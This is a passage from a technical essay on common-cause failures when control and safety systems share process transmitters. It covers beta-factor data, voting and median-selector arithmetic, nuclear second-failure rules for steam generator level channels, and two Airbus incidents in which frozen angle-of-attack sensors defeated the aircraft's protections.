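| Each event as one pair | 13% | 21% | 33% |
| Share of neighbours | 18% | 19% | 33% |

The researchers gave most weight to the neighbour estimate. They then chose 15% for all four types of transmitter, partly because temperature and flow transmitters had so few failures.

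The 15% is therefore partly a judgement. It looks optimistic for pressure transmitters, where it lies below all three estimates. But nine is the smallest group size that fits the level data, so the neighbour estimate is as high as those data allow. With groups of 20, the same 54 failures would give about 7%, close to the old handbook value. The records are good evidence that 6% was too low for these six installations, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 12% from 18%.

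### What had gone wrong

Most of the joint failures began with a choice someone made or a value someone entered. In the largest event, nine level transmitters used the wrong measuring principle for their application. Hauge and colleagues note that many vessels are difficult to measure and it may be hard to find one principle that works in every operating condition. Two more level transmitters had wrong values in their data sheets.

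Five pressure transmitters failed because of unclear measuring principles and incorrect calibration, in a place where the zero point was unusually difficult to set. Three others had their measuring range set the opposite way to what the designers intended. Four flow transmitters had problems because the designers assumed a higher flow than the pipe carried.

These cases account for 23 of the 32 failures. Dirt and cold account for another five. Technicians found clogged tubing in three pressure transmitters close to one another, first in one and then, two or three weeks later, in the other two on the same day. Two flow transmitters became unstable at the same time in low temperatures. The remaining four failures, in two pairs, have no recorded cause. In one of these pairs, staff happened to notice that the control room showed a lower pressure than the field gauges.

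The records also include frozen impulse lines, as in the refinery heater. Ice or hydrate, an ice-like solid that forms from gas and water, blocked the lines of five level and four pressure transmitters. No two of these failures coincided, so the researchers listed them only as failures that could have become common-cause. At these installations, mistakes in design and set-up disabled several transmitters at once more often than freezing did.

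Weather protection and separate tappings do not prevent such mistakes when the same engineers specify both the control transmitter and the trip transmitter.

Such mistakes can also last longer than half a test interval, which is the duration the PFD formula assumes. If a technician introduces a calibration error during one test and finds it at the next, the transmitter has been useless for the whole interval. Hauge and colleagues recommend better test procedures, quality checks on maintenance work and more training in calibration. Calibration errors seemed to become less common at one installation after it trained its staff to calibrate gas detectors.

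Hauge and colleagues classified four of the 54 level-transmitter failures as drift, and none of the four was part of a common-cause event. But four is a very small sample. If β were 15%, the chance of finding no common-cause failures among four would be 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

The classification may also hide some drift. All three level events are classed as erratic or wrong measurement, yet elsewhere the researchers write that many level-transmitter failures came from drift as the density of the liquid varied. A change in density could affect every transmitter on the vessel whose reading depends on density. The researchers advise regular checks of the zero point and suggest that plants consider alarms for deviations between readings.

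### The 2021 handbook

SINTEF has since revised the industry's handbook. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) uses about 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders from seven operators and 54 facilities. The equipment, on platforms and on land, had operated for more than three billion hours in total. According to SINTEF, the Norwegian oil company Equinor recommends the handbook for its own calculations.

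The new edition based its β values on the 2015 study, but for shutdown valves above the water it gives 8%, which lies between the 5% of the 2013 edition and the 12% that Hauge and colleagues had suggested. These differences show how unsettled β values still are, so the calculations below use two values for transmitters, 6% and 15%.

### What β does to three voting sensors

Take the transmitter from The 61508 Association's example again, with a λ of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests λτ is 0.00438. The plain formula gives these results:

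| Arrangement | Separate failures | Shared causes | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | – | – | 2.2×10⁻³ |
| 2oo3, β = 0 | 1.9×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 1.9×10⁻⁵ |
| 2oo3, β = 6% | 1.7×10⁻⁵ | 1.3×10⁻⁴ | 1.5×10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo3, β = 15% | 1.4×10⁻⁵ | 3.3×10⁻⁴ | 3.4×10⁻⁴ |

Three voting sensors would be about 114 times better than one if they had no shared causes of failure. They are 15 times better with a β of 6% and about six times better with a β of 15%. Applying the PDS factor for 2oo3 voting to the 15% raises the PFD to 6.8×10⁻⁴, which makes three sensors about three times better than one.

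The failure rate is uncertain too. In the 2015 records, pressure transmitters had 44 dangerous undetected failures in 32.3 million hours, or about 1.4×10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly three times the rate in the example. Level transmitters failed at about 4.4×10⁻⁶ per hour. With that rate and a β of 15%, the PFD of three voting level transmitters is about 3.9×10⁻³, which is higher than that of the single transmitter in the table. The 61508 Association warns that the failure rates of similar components often differ from the norm by up to a factor of three in either direction.

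The transmitters' β may have little effect on the trip's overall performance. In The 61508 Association's example, the shutdown valves contribute a PFD of 1.05×10⁻³, several times as much as the transmitters. Raising the transmitters' β from 10% to 15%, with a similar change for the input cards, lowers the trip's total risk reduction factor only from 777 to 717. An engineer who looks only at the trip's rating could reasonably conclude that common causes among the transmitters are unimportant.

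### Control and trip transmitters that fail together

The conclusion changes when one of the transmitters belongs to the control system. The calculation below is an illustration and not a result from the Norwegian study. It applies β between a plant's control transmitter and its only trip transmitter, and it rests on several assumptions:

- Both transmitters have a λ of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, or 0.00438 failures a year.
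- Each such failure of the control transmitter makes the controller drive the process past the trip limit.
- A shared cause disables both transmitters at once and in the same direction.
- Technicians test the trip transmitter once a year and find every fault.
- The logic solver and the shutdown valve always work, and no other layer of protection helps.

If the transmitters are fully independent, an accident requires the control transmitter to fail while the trip transmitter already has a hidden fault. The accident rate is then 0.00438 × 0.00219, or about 1×10⁻⁵ a year.

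If the two transmitters are separate but alike, with a β of 15%, they fail together 0.15 × 0.00438 = 6.6×10⁻⁴ times a year. Each joint failure creates the demand and disables the trip. Independent failures that happen to overlap add only about 7×10⁻⁶ a year.

If the two systems share one transmitter, every dangerous failure leads to an accident, and the rate is the full 4.4×10⁻³ a year.

| Control and trip transmitters | Sensor-caused accidents per year | About once in |
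|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1×10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| Separate but alike (β = 15%) | 6.6×10⁻⁴ | 1,500 years |
| Shared | 4.4×10⁻³ | 230 years |

A second transmitter of the same type is worth having because it cuts the accident rate by a factor of between six and seven. But an analyst who treats the two as independent will expect a reduction by a factor of more than 450, and will underestimate the accident rate by a factor of almost 70. The underestimate is still a factor of 28 with a β of 6%, and more than five with a β of 1%, the lowest value the IEC checklist allows for sensors.

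More frequent testing barely helps the similar pair, just as it barely helps a shared transmitter, because the rate of joint failures, βλ, doesn't depend on the test interval, τ. Adding two more trip transmitters of the same type would not help either, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables them all.

Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. Many wrong readings would not push the process to its limit, and operators would notice some of them. A gross set-up error might also be found when the plant first starts. These effects would reduce the accident rates in all three rows, though not necessarily by the same factor.

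Using 15% is more open to doubt. Hauge and colleagues studied mostly safety equipment, and they did not measure how often a control transmitter fails together with the trip transmitter beside it. The value seems a reasonable substitute where the two transmitters are the same model, on the same vessel and maintained by the same technicians. Where they differ in design, the analyst has to judge each sensor's share of common-cause failures separately.

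The figure for separate transmitters also assumes that they are in fact separate. If both connect to one tapping, a plugged tapping always disables both, and an average beta factor represents that poorly. Rausand and Lundteigen show a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, in which a plugged common tap and a miscalibration are separate events. The beta factor then covers only the causes that the tree does not list. Hauge and colleagues describe a similar case, in which shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. The valves all depended on one hydraulic unit, which had probably been left with air in its lines after an overhaul. The researchers would ideally model that unit as a separate source of failure.

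### What one average leaves out

The suggested 15% is an average over installations that differed widely. For shutdown valves, where Hauge and colleagues had the most data, β ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. Some installations had no common-cause events for certain equipment, while at one installation every dangerous undetected failure of a fire damper was common-cause. If β for the pair of transmitters above varied from 5% to 40%, the accident rate would range from about once in 4,400 years to once in 570.

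A plant can't easily measure its own β, because joint failures are too rare. Hauge and colleagues discuss a plant that assumed a β of 10% for its shutdown valves and then saw no common-cause failures in ten years. The plant could probably lower that estimate somewhat, but not to zero. Hauge and colleagues also wrote equipment-specific checklists for adjusting the averages to local conditions. These cover several kinds of valve, fire dampers, and gas and fire detectors, but not process transmitters.

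The assumption that a shared cause disables every sensor is also crude. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an alternative model in which shocks arrive at random and each sensor has its own chance of failing. If that chance is 20%, a shock disables at least two of three sensors 10.4% of the time and all three only 0.8% of the time. The choice of voting scheme matters much more under this model, but using it requires knowing how many shocks the sensors survived, which plants have little reason to record. Neither model describes an attacker, who can choose which sensors to falsify and when.

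The calculation for the control and trip transmitters also fits slow faults poorly, because it assumes a shock that disables both at once. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish this kind of shock from a stress, such as heat, humidity or vibration, that makes sensors fail one after another. If heat makes one transmitter drift in March and the other in June, their readings disagree for three months, and a technician who finds the first fault can check the second transmitter before it fails.

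## Three shared transmitters in refineries and nuclear plants

When two transmitters disagree, operators know that at least one is wrong but not which. A third transmitter usually shows which one it is, and makes sharing much easier to defend. Kenexis reports that many plants, often oil refineries, put three transmitters on a critical level, flow or pressure and connect them to the safety system with two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting. A smaller number of plants also send the same three signals to the control system, which usually acts on the middle reading.

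In this arrangement, repeaters copy each transmitter's signal to both the safety system's logic solver and the control system. The safety system typically powers the repeaters, so a power failure on the control side should not cut off the trip's readings.

### One, two and three stuck transmitters

The level vessel from the single-transmitter example, with its set point of 50% and low-level trip at 20%, now has three transmitters, A, B and C.

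Suppose transmitter A sticks at 52%. B and C still follow the true level, so the median is one of their readings, or A's if it lies between them, and the controller continues to work normally. If the inflow stops and the level drops, B and C both fall below 20% and the trip acts.

The same holds for any single fault, however large. If A reads above B and C, the median is the higher of those two, and if A reads below them, the median is the lower. Either way, the controller's input stays within the range of the two healthy readings.

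An average doesn't have this property. If the controller used the average of the three readings and A failed at 100%, it would drain the vessel until B and C read 25%, because (100 + 25 + 25)/3 = 50. A learned controller that takes all three readings as separate inputs isn't guaranteed to have it either, unless a median selector comes before the controller.

Suppose B sticks at 51% a few months after A, before anyone has noticed A's fault. The readings are 52%, 51% and C's true 50%, so the median is 51%. The controller opens the outlet valve to bring the level down. C's reading falls to 40%, then 30%, but the median stays at 51% and the valve keeps opening. When the level falls below 20%, only C votes for a shutdown, so the trip, which needs two votes, does not activate.

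The result is different if B sticks at 48%, on the other side of the set point. While the true level is between 48% and 52%, C has the middle reading and control is normal. If the level drops below 48%, the median stops at 48%, which is below the set point, so the controller closes the outlet and the level recovers. The process shows no sign of trouble, but the trip no longer works, because C will again be the only vote if the outlet valve later jams open.

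Kenexis says the demand arrives when the second transmitter fails. This is true when both readings stick on the same side of the set point. If each is equally likely to stick above or below it, half of all pairs will stick on opposite sides and leave the vessel running without a working trip.

| Stuck transmitters | What the controller does | Low-level trip |
|---|---|---|
| A at 52% | Holds the level near 50% | Acts when B and C both pass 20% |
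| A at 52%, B at 51% | Drains the vessel | Does not act: only C votes |
| A at 52%, B at 48% | Keeps the level near 50% | Would not act if something else drained the vessel |
| A at 52%, B at 51%, C at 51% | Drains the vessel | Does not act: no reading moves |

Median selection and 2oo3 voting are equivalent, because at least two of three readings are below 20% exactly when the middle one is. The trip therefore acts when the median passes the limit, while the controller steers the same median toward the set point. In effect, the plant still has one shared measurement, but it takes two bad transmitters to corrupt it. If all three drift by the same amount, the median drifts with them, and the equations for a single shared transmitter apply again.

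### Failures that remain unprotected

Kenexis warns its customers about three situations in which the trip would not protect the plant. Two are in the table: hidden faults in two transmitters, and a common cause that defeats all three. In the third situation, two transmitters are known to have failed, and both the controller and the trip are running on the last one. If that transmitter sticks before anyone repairs the others, the plant has the same problem as the refinery heater with its single flow transmitter.

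Plants can deal with the pair of hidden faults by adding a deviation alarm, which sounds when one reading differs from the others by more than a set amount. If the alarm detects A's fault, technicians can repair A before B fails. But it may take a long time to detect a stuck reading, because good control keeps the true level close to the value at which A stuck. With a 5-point alarm limit, a transmitter stuck at 52% stays unnoticed as long as the level remains between 47% and 57%. Operators could find the fault sooner by briefly moving the set point or by looking for a reading that has lost its normal small fluctuations.

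A deviation alarm can't detect a drift that all three transmitters share. Kenexis adds that a plant can't claim to solve the common-cause problem by buying extra transmitters to separate control from shutdown. That seems right if the extra transmitters are the same type and connect to the vessel the same way, but too strong if they measure level by a different principle.

When a plant is running on its last transmitter, Kenexis recommends a short limit on repair time, such as 72 hours. At the failure rate used earlier, 4.4×10⁻³ a year, the chance that the transmitter fails is about 1 in 28,000 during a 72-hour repair and 1 in 2,800 during a 30-day repair.

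The last transmitter might also already have a hidden fault. With yearly tests, the average chance of this is λτ/2, or about 1 in 460, which is about 60 times the chance of a new failure within 72 hours. Faster repair helps little with such a fault, because the controller starts acting on the bad reading as soon as it has no other. It would be safer to check the last transmitter before relying on it.

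Nuclear plants can avoid this situation. In its guidance for reviewers, the NRC (2007) expects a computer-based safety system that detects a failed instrument to put the affected function in a safe state, for example by counting the instrument as a vote to trip, unless an operator has already bypassed it. With 2oo3 voting, two detected failures then shut the plant down. A refinery could do the same, but this would cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

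### Accident rates with three shared transmitters

The numerical example extends to three shared transmitters, with the same failure rate λ, yearly tests and assumption that every failure pushes the reading in the dangerous direction.

Any of the three transmitters can fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 3λ. Each stays hidden for half the test interval on average, and during that time either of the other two can fail, at a combined rate of 2λ. The rate of independent double failures is therefore

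3λ × 2λ × τ/2 = 3λ²τ ≈ 6×10⁻⁵ a year

A common cause adds βλ, or 6.6×10⁻⁴ a year with a β of 15%.

If a deviation alarm detects every first failure immediately and technicians repair it within 72 hours, the exposure shrinks from six months to three days. The rate of independent double failures then falls to about 1×10⁻⁶ a year.

| Arrangement | Independent failures per year | Common cause per year | Accident about once in |
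|---|---|---|---|
| One shared transmitter | 4.4×10⁻³ | – | 230 years |
| Three shared | 6×10⁻⁵ | 6.6×10⁻⁴ | 1,400 years |
| Three shared, with the alarm and 72-hour repairs | 1×10⁻⁶ | 6.6×10⁻⁴ | 1,500 years |
| One for control and three separate ones for the trip, all alike | 8×10⁻⁸ | 6.6×10⁻⁴ | 1,500 years |

Three shared transmitters are about six times safer than one. The alarm and the repair limit nearly eliminate the independent double failures, but they barely change the total, because common causes account for more than 90% of it. Complete separation with four similar transmitters doesn't improve the total much either. With any of these arrangements, a plant limited to one accident in 10,000 years would need another layer of protection or transmitters less likely to fail together.

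The table probably makes the shared arrangement look safer than it is, because the beta factor assumes that every common cause disables all the transmitters, when some disable only two. Two wrong readings can cause an accident when control and trip share three transmitters, but the separate arrangement needs at least three, one from the control transmitter and two from the trip transmitters. If the 15% is a value for a pair, as in the Norwegian PDS method, the rate for three shared transmitters doubles to 1.3×10⁻³ a year, or once in 760 years.

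The assumption about direction has the opposite effect. As with the level vessel, some pairs of stuck transmitters leave control intact and cause an accident only if something else also goes wrong.

The formula for independent failures is also an approximation. IEC 61508 has its own formula for how often a 2oo3 group fails dangerously, which Omeiri, Hamaidi and colleagues (2020) checked against more detailed models in *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration*. For systems that shut the plant down when they detect a dangerous fault, they found that the formula omits some terms and underestimates the failure rate. In the example above, even doubling the independent term would matter less than a small change in β.

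### The case for sharing

The best argument for sharing three transmitters is that it makes the control system more reliable. In a separated plant with one control transmitter, a single fault can create a demand on the trip, while with median selection it takes two faults. Boudreaux argues that sharing redundant sensors can improve overall reliability because the plant keeps both control and protection when one device fails.

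Westinghouse, which designed many American nuclear plants, had the control system take many of its readings from the protection system's instruments. Erin and Adams (1988) explain in *Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector for Northern States Power* that the two systems needed almost the same measurements, and that sharing them greatly reduced calibration and maintenance work. Sharing also made false trips less likely, because the control and protection readings could not drift apart.

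Suppose the set point is 28.0 bar and the trip point is 29.0 bar. If a separate control transmitter reads 0.3 bar low and the trip transmitter reads 0.3 bar high, the display shows 28.0 bar while the trip receives 28.6 bar. Only 0.4 bar of the intended margin is left, and a small disturbance could shut the plant down unnecessarily. With a shared reading, the margin is always 1.0 bar.

When control and trip share transmitters, the plant can no longer detect an error from a disagreement between their readings. With three shared transmitters, it can compare them with one another instead, but a single one allows no such check. This is a good reason for the minimum of three that the Emerson engineer Len Laskowski advised.

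Boudreaux also mentions two shared sensors as an option, with either 1oo2 or 2oo2 voting. One false reading is enough to shut the plant down under 1oo2 voting, while one stuck reading is enough to prevent a shutdown under 2oo2. Two readings have no middle value, so the controller needs some other rule for choosing between them.

Three transmitters with median selection seem to fall outside the ban in clause 11.2.10 of IEC 61511, since no single transmitter failure creates a demand or disables the trip. But the plant still has to assess common-cause failures, and Kenexis tells its customers that the standards don't promote sharing transmitters. Some customers judge the remaining risk tolerable, given the design and strict maintenance procedures, while others prefer separate transmitters.

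The argument for sharing is reasonable when the alternative is one control transmitter and one similar trip transmitter. In the earlier calculation, that pair had an accident about once in 1,500 years, almost the same as three shared transmitters. The pair would also have more false trips. The argument is weaker for a plant that can afford a control transmitter of a different type.

### The nuclear rule on a second failure

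The test in IEC 61511 is whether the overall risk is acceptable, while American nuclear regulation starts from a count of failures. The NRC does not accept a reliability calculation as the only evidence that a protection system is good enough, according to its *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015).

The basic rule is General Design Criterion 24, in Appendix A of the federal nuclear regulations at 10 CFR 50. It allows control and protection to share a channel, meaning a transmitter with its wiring and electronics. But if that channel fails, the rest of the protection system must still meet all the requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

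Clause 4.7 of IEEE 279, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, applies when one random failure can both make the control system create a dangerous condition and disable a channel that should protect against it. The remaining channels must then be able to protect the plant even after a second random failure.

Reactors with construction permits from 1971 to early 1999 must meet either IEEE 279 or its successor, IEEE 603, which deals with the same interaction in clause 6.3. In its guidance on clause 4.7 of IEEE 279, the NRC stresses that the problem goes beyond electrical isolation. An isolation device can stop a short circuit in the control system from damaging the protection system, but it doesn't stop the controller from acting on a false reading.

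The test can be applied by counting channels. Suppose a plant has three channels with two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, and the controller uses one of them. If that channel fails and creates the demand for a trip, and the second random failure disables another channel, only one of the two channels needed for the trip is left.

| Design | Failures to assume | Working channels left | Votes needed | Meets the rule |
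|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2oo3, controller uses one channel | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2oo4, controller uses one channel | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2oo3, controller uses the median | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The median selector is acceptable because one bad channel no longer creates a demand on the protection system, so the second-failure rule doesn't apply. The protection system must still tolerate any single failure, and two good channels are enough for that. The NRC's 2007 guidance lists both methods as previously accepted: adding redundancy to the protection system, or checking the data so that the control system receives a valid input.

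### Water level in a steam generator

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of tubes inside a steam generator and boils the water around them. The steam drives the turbine, and pumps supply feedwater to replace the water that boils off. The reactor loses a way to remove heat if the water level falls too low, and water can enter the steam pipes if it rises too high. The NRC's *Request for Action Related to Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-47* (1989) warns that the extra weight and sudden pressure shocks could contribute to a broken steam line, and that safety valves might stick open after discharging water.

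Beaver Valley Unit 2 in Pennsylvania had three level channels on each steam generator. Two very low readings would trip the reactor, while two very high readings would trip the turbine and shut off the feedwater. Channel III also supplied the level signal for the feedwater valve. The NRC questioned whether this design met the second-failure rule, and Blackburn (1984) answered for Westinghouse in *Beaver Valley Unit 2 Failure of Feedwater Control Channel Used for Protection*.

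Blackburn assumed that channel III failed low while the reactor was at full power. The controller would respond by opening the feedwater valve, which would be fully open after 9 seconds. The water level would rise while channel III reported an empty steam generator. What happened next depended on how another channel failed:

| Channel I | Channel II | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fails low | Works | Two low readings trip the reactor at once, and the feedwater valves are shut after about 15 seconds |
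| Fails high | Works | Channel II reaches the high limit and provides the second high vote, so the feedwater shuts off |
| Freezes at a normal level | Works | Channel II gives the only high vote, so the feedwater keeps flowing |

The frozen channel is the dangerous one, although its reading looks the most normal. In Westinghouse's simulation, channel II reached the high limit after 143 seconds with a new core and 146 seconds with an old one. Water would take more than 600 seconds to reach the top of the steam generator.

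Blackburn argued that those ten minutes gave operators enough time to shut off the feedwater. An alarm would warn them as soon as channel III failed, the problem was easy to diagnose, and operators often practised responding to it in training. The analysis also found no danger to the reactor core from the extra feedwater.

This is a fair argument that the consequences would be manageable, but it doesn't make the design meet clause 4.7, because the clause requires the remaining channels to protect the plant. The argument also relies on operators to interpret three conflicting level readings, one showing the steam generator empty, one normal and one overfull. They would have other clues, such as more feedwater flowing in than steam flowing out.

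### A fourth channel or a median selector

The same weakness exists in the other direction. If the control channel fails high, the controller closes the feedwater valve and the level falls. The failed channel can't vote for a low-level trip, so a frozen second channel would prevent the trip.

Beaver Valley had another trip that could cover this case. It acted when steam flow and feedwater flow didn't match and at least one of two level channels read low. Neither was the control channel, and if one froze, the other could still meet the low-level condition.

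Prairie Island, a two-reactor plant in Minnesota, also had a low-feedwater-flow trip. Erin and Adams proposed removing the trip and installing a median selector, so that one bad level channel could no longer move the valve. If the three channels read 30%, 40% and 50%, the selector passes 40% to the feedwater controller. Westinghouse had previously used a fourth level channel for the same purpose. *Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector* (Erin, 1989) proposed the same selector for the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

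Westinghouse expected the selector to make feedwater control more reliable and reduce fatigue in important components. Feedwater control was worth improving. More than two decades later, *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* (Thomas, Whaley and Federico, 2012) still listed feedwater control, together with turbine control, among the leading causes of unplanned nuclear outages.

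The selector can also fail. If it got stuck on one channel, the plant would be back to the original design, possibly without anyone noticing. Erin and Adams acknowledge that the protection lasts only as long as the selector chooses the middle reading. Their design therefore includes automatic diagnostics and lets technicians test the selection while the plant is operating.

A fourth channel and a median selector both satisfy the rule, but the fourth channel protects better against hidden faults. With a fourth channel and 2oo4 voting, the trip still works after the control channel and one other have failed. With a median selector and only three channels, two failures in the same direction can move the valve and block the trip, just as in the refinery vessel. However, the selector prevents the upset that every failure of a single control channel would otherwise cause.

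The selector therefore depends on someone finding the first bad channel before another one fails. Under the NRC's guidance on IEEE 279, designers must assume any failure that tests can't reveal, in addition to the random single failure. The most common check for sensors is to compare the redundant channels with one another. Like a refinery's deviation alarm, this check can miss a reading that sticks close to the normal level.

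### Exceptions and common causes

The NRC did not always require a fourth channel or a selector. In 1989, five years after Blackburn's analysis, its staff reviewed protection against overfilling steam generators at Westinghouse-designed plants. They accepted 2oo4 voting, and also 2oo3 voting with one channel used for both control and protection.

The staff attached conditions to both designs. The overfill protection and the feedwater control could not share a power source or a cabinet, and a single fire should be unlikely to damage the cables of both. Plants also had to test the protection regularly. These conditions do not change what happens when the shared channel fails low and another freezes. For boiling-water reactors, the staff even accepted overfill trips that used a single sensor, under similar conditions.

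The staff based these decisions partly on risk estimates that accounted for shared sensors. They also concluded that operators could handle upsets from control failures, as long as the failures left enough protection channels working. So in practice, the nuclear approach to overfilling was closer to IEC 61511's test of acceptable risk than the wording of clause 4.7 suggests.

The second-failure rule also does little to address common-cause failure, the largest term in the refinery calculation, because the rule counts random failures and a common cause can disable three or four channels at once. The 2018 edition of IEEE 603 has a separate clause on common-cause failure. In December 2025 the NRC published a draft guide, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems*, to accompany a rule change that adds this edition to the regulations. Under the draft, the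 clause's opening sentence is a requirement, so designers must address common causes that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The methods in the rest of the clause are guidance, and plants may use risk estimates to argue that a particular common cause is unlikely or would do little harm.

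## Two Airbus incidents in which frozen sensors outvoted a working one

Official investigators have documented aircraft incidents in which three redundant sensors served both control and protection. Airbus's A320 family has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In one incident in 2008 and another in 2014, two of the three froze while the third kept working. In 2008, the protection against stalling did not act when the crew needed it, and seven people died. In 2014, it acted when it was not needed and pushed a passenger flight into a steep descent.

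### How the computers compare three sensors

A wing produces more lift as its angle of attack increases, but beyond a certain angle the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls. Each angle-of-attack sensor has a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns with the airflow, and electronics that convert the vane's position into a signal. The flight control computers use this signal when they translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

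In their usual mode, called normal law, the computers also keep the angle from getting too high. According to the German air accident bureau's interim report on the second incident (BFU, 2015), this protection begins at an angle called AlphaProt. If the pilot then lets go of the sidestick, the computers lower the nose until the measured angle returns to AlphaProt. Pulling the stick all the way back gives a slightly higher angle, AlphaMax, which is still below the stall. If the computers lose too many inputs, they drop to alternate law or direct law, which have fewer protections.

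The computers continually compare each of the three readings with the average of all three. If a reading is too far from the average, they reject the unit that supplied it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers calculate with those two and use sensor 3 only as a check.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both freeze at an angle f, and sensor 3 correctly reads a. Then:

- the average is (2f + a)/3
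- each frozen sensor differs from it by |a − f|/3
- the working sensor differs from it by 2|a − f|/3

The working sensor is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so it is the first to cross the rejection threshold. If the gap is too small for any rejection, the computers still use sensors 1 and 2. Either way they act on the frozen readings, because the comparison counts sensors that agree as working.

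### Perpignan, 27 November 2008

XL Airways Germany was about to return an A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand, after maintenance and repainting at Perpignan in southern France. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with water. The maintenance manual requires tape over the gap around the base of each sensor, but the workers probably had not masked the sensors properly, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report by the French investigation bureau BEA. Water got into at least two of them. Electric current heats the vanes in flight, but nothing heats the inside of the sensor bodies.

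At about 32,000 feet the water froze, and sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving within two minutes of each other. Albright, who reproduces long extracts from the BEA's final report, gives their positions as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal for cruising flight. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning because the sensors had stuck at almost the same time and angle.

About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft down to check that the protection would stop it from stalling. The true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen readings stayed the same, so the protection could not act. Sensor 3 still set off the stall warning at 99 knots, so that warning evidently did not require a matching reading from a second sensor.

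The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, the standard technique. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The protection normally stops this trimming once the angle gets too high, but the frozen sensors had disabled that safeguard too. The extra thrust raised the nose further. The computers then dropped to direct law, in which the pilots must trim by hand, and nobody acted on the message to do so. The nose rose to 57 degrees above the horizon, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died, according to the BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*.

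### The crew's part in the accident

In its statement of probable cause, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reprints, the BEA concluded that the crew lost control after an improvised demonstration of a protection that could not work because the sensors were blocked. The contributing factors include the low height, the pilots' workload and the use of a check programme written for test crews. The two XL Airways pilots had no specific training for such a flight. The Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit with them had practised the programme in two simulator sessions but had never made a flight of this kind.

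Air traffic control had refused the manoeuvres the crew wanted, so they shortened the flight and fitted in checks where they could. The Air New Zealand pilot had mentioned that the low-speed check should be done at about 14,000 feet, but the crew began it at about 4,000. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators thought the captain and the Air New Zealand pilot treated it as a demonstration rather than a check. In other words, they were waiting for the protection to work and had no plan in case it didn't.

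The programme listed minimum speeds at which they should have stopped. The captain asked for speed values, but the Air New Zealand pilot just told him to slow down until the protection activated. The aircraft slowed below its minimum speed of 107 knots seven seconds before the stall warning.

Those listed speeds mattered because they did not depend on the sensors, whereas the limits on the cockpit display did. With the angle readings frozen, the displayed limits were a fixed proportion of the aircraft's current speed. If that proportion were 70%, for example, the display would show a limit of 126 knots when the aircraft was flying at 180 knots and 84 knots when it was flying at 120, so the aircraft could never slow to the displayed limit.

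Another clue was a message to check the gross weight, which the crew did not notice. It appeared because one computer estimated the weight from the angle of attack, another estimated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned, and the two estimates did not match.

The accident probably would not have happened without both the frozen sensors and the improvised check. With working sensors, the protection should have kept the aircraft from stalling. If the crew had done the check at 14,000 feet, or had firmly decided to stop the check at 107 knots, they would have had a much better chance of landing and reporting a fault.

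### Bilbao, 5 November 2014

The second aircraft was a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich, according to SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. It took off in rain with 109 people on board, and within about nine minutes sensors 1 and 2 had stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. Airbus found, in an analysis in the BFU report, that they had frozen at about 19,500 feet, where the air was −35°C.

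In this case the limit, AlphaProt, moved towards the frozen reading because it falls as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675 it was 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the angle the computers had calculated. The autopilot allows an excess of up to 1 degree, so it stayed on. The co-pilot then noticed something odd about the displayed speeds and disengaged the autopilot as a reasonable precaution. The protection immediately pushed the nose down.

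The computers were now in the same position as the flow controller on the frozen refinery heater. They kept lowering the nose to reduce a reading that could not change. As the aircraft descended it gained speed, which lowered AlphaProt still further below the frozen reading. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the rate of descent still reached 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet in a minute and a half.

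Pulling back on the stick worked because AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees when the descent began, well above the frozen reading. But AlphaMax falls as the Mach number rises. If it had fallen below the frozen reading, even holding the stick fully back would have commanded a smaller angle than the computers were receiving. That would explain why EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), an order from the European aviation regulator, warns that in the worst case pilots cannot stop the nose-down movement.

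About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected the data from sensor 3, the only one that was working. The fault display then showed a failure message for sensor 3. On advice from Lufthansa's technicians, the crew switched off the air data unit that sensor 3 feeds. Nothing changed, so they switched it on again. The technicians then studied the individual readings and concluded that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen.

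At their suggestion the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so this made them drop to alternate law, which switched off the protection. By then the pilots had been pulling back on the stick for almost an hour to keep the aircraft level. The autopilot worked again, and the crew landed safely at their destination.

The manufacturer later examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. The ice had melted by then, and a frozen impulse line in a refinery can pass its next test for the same reason.

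### Warnings and repairs

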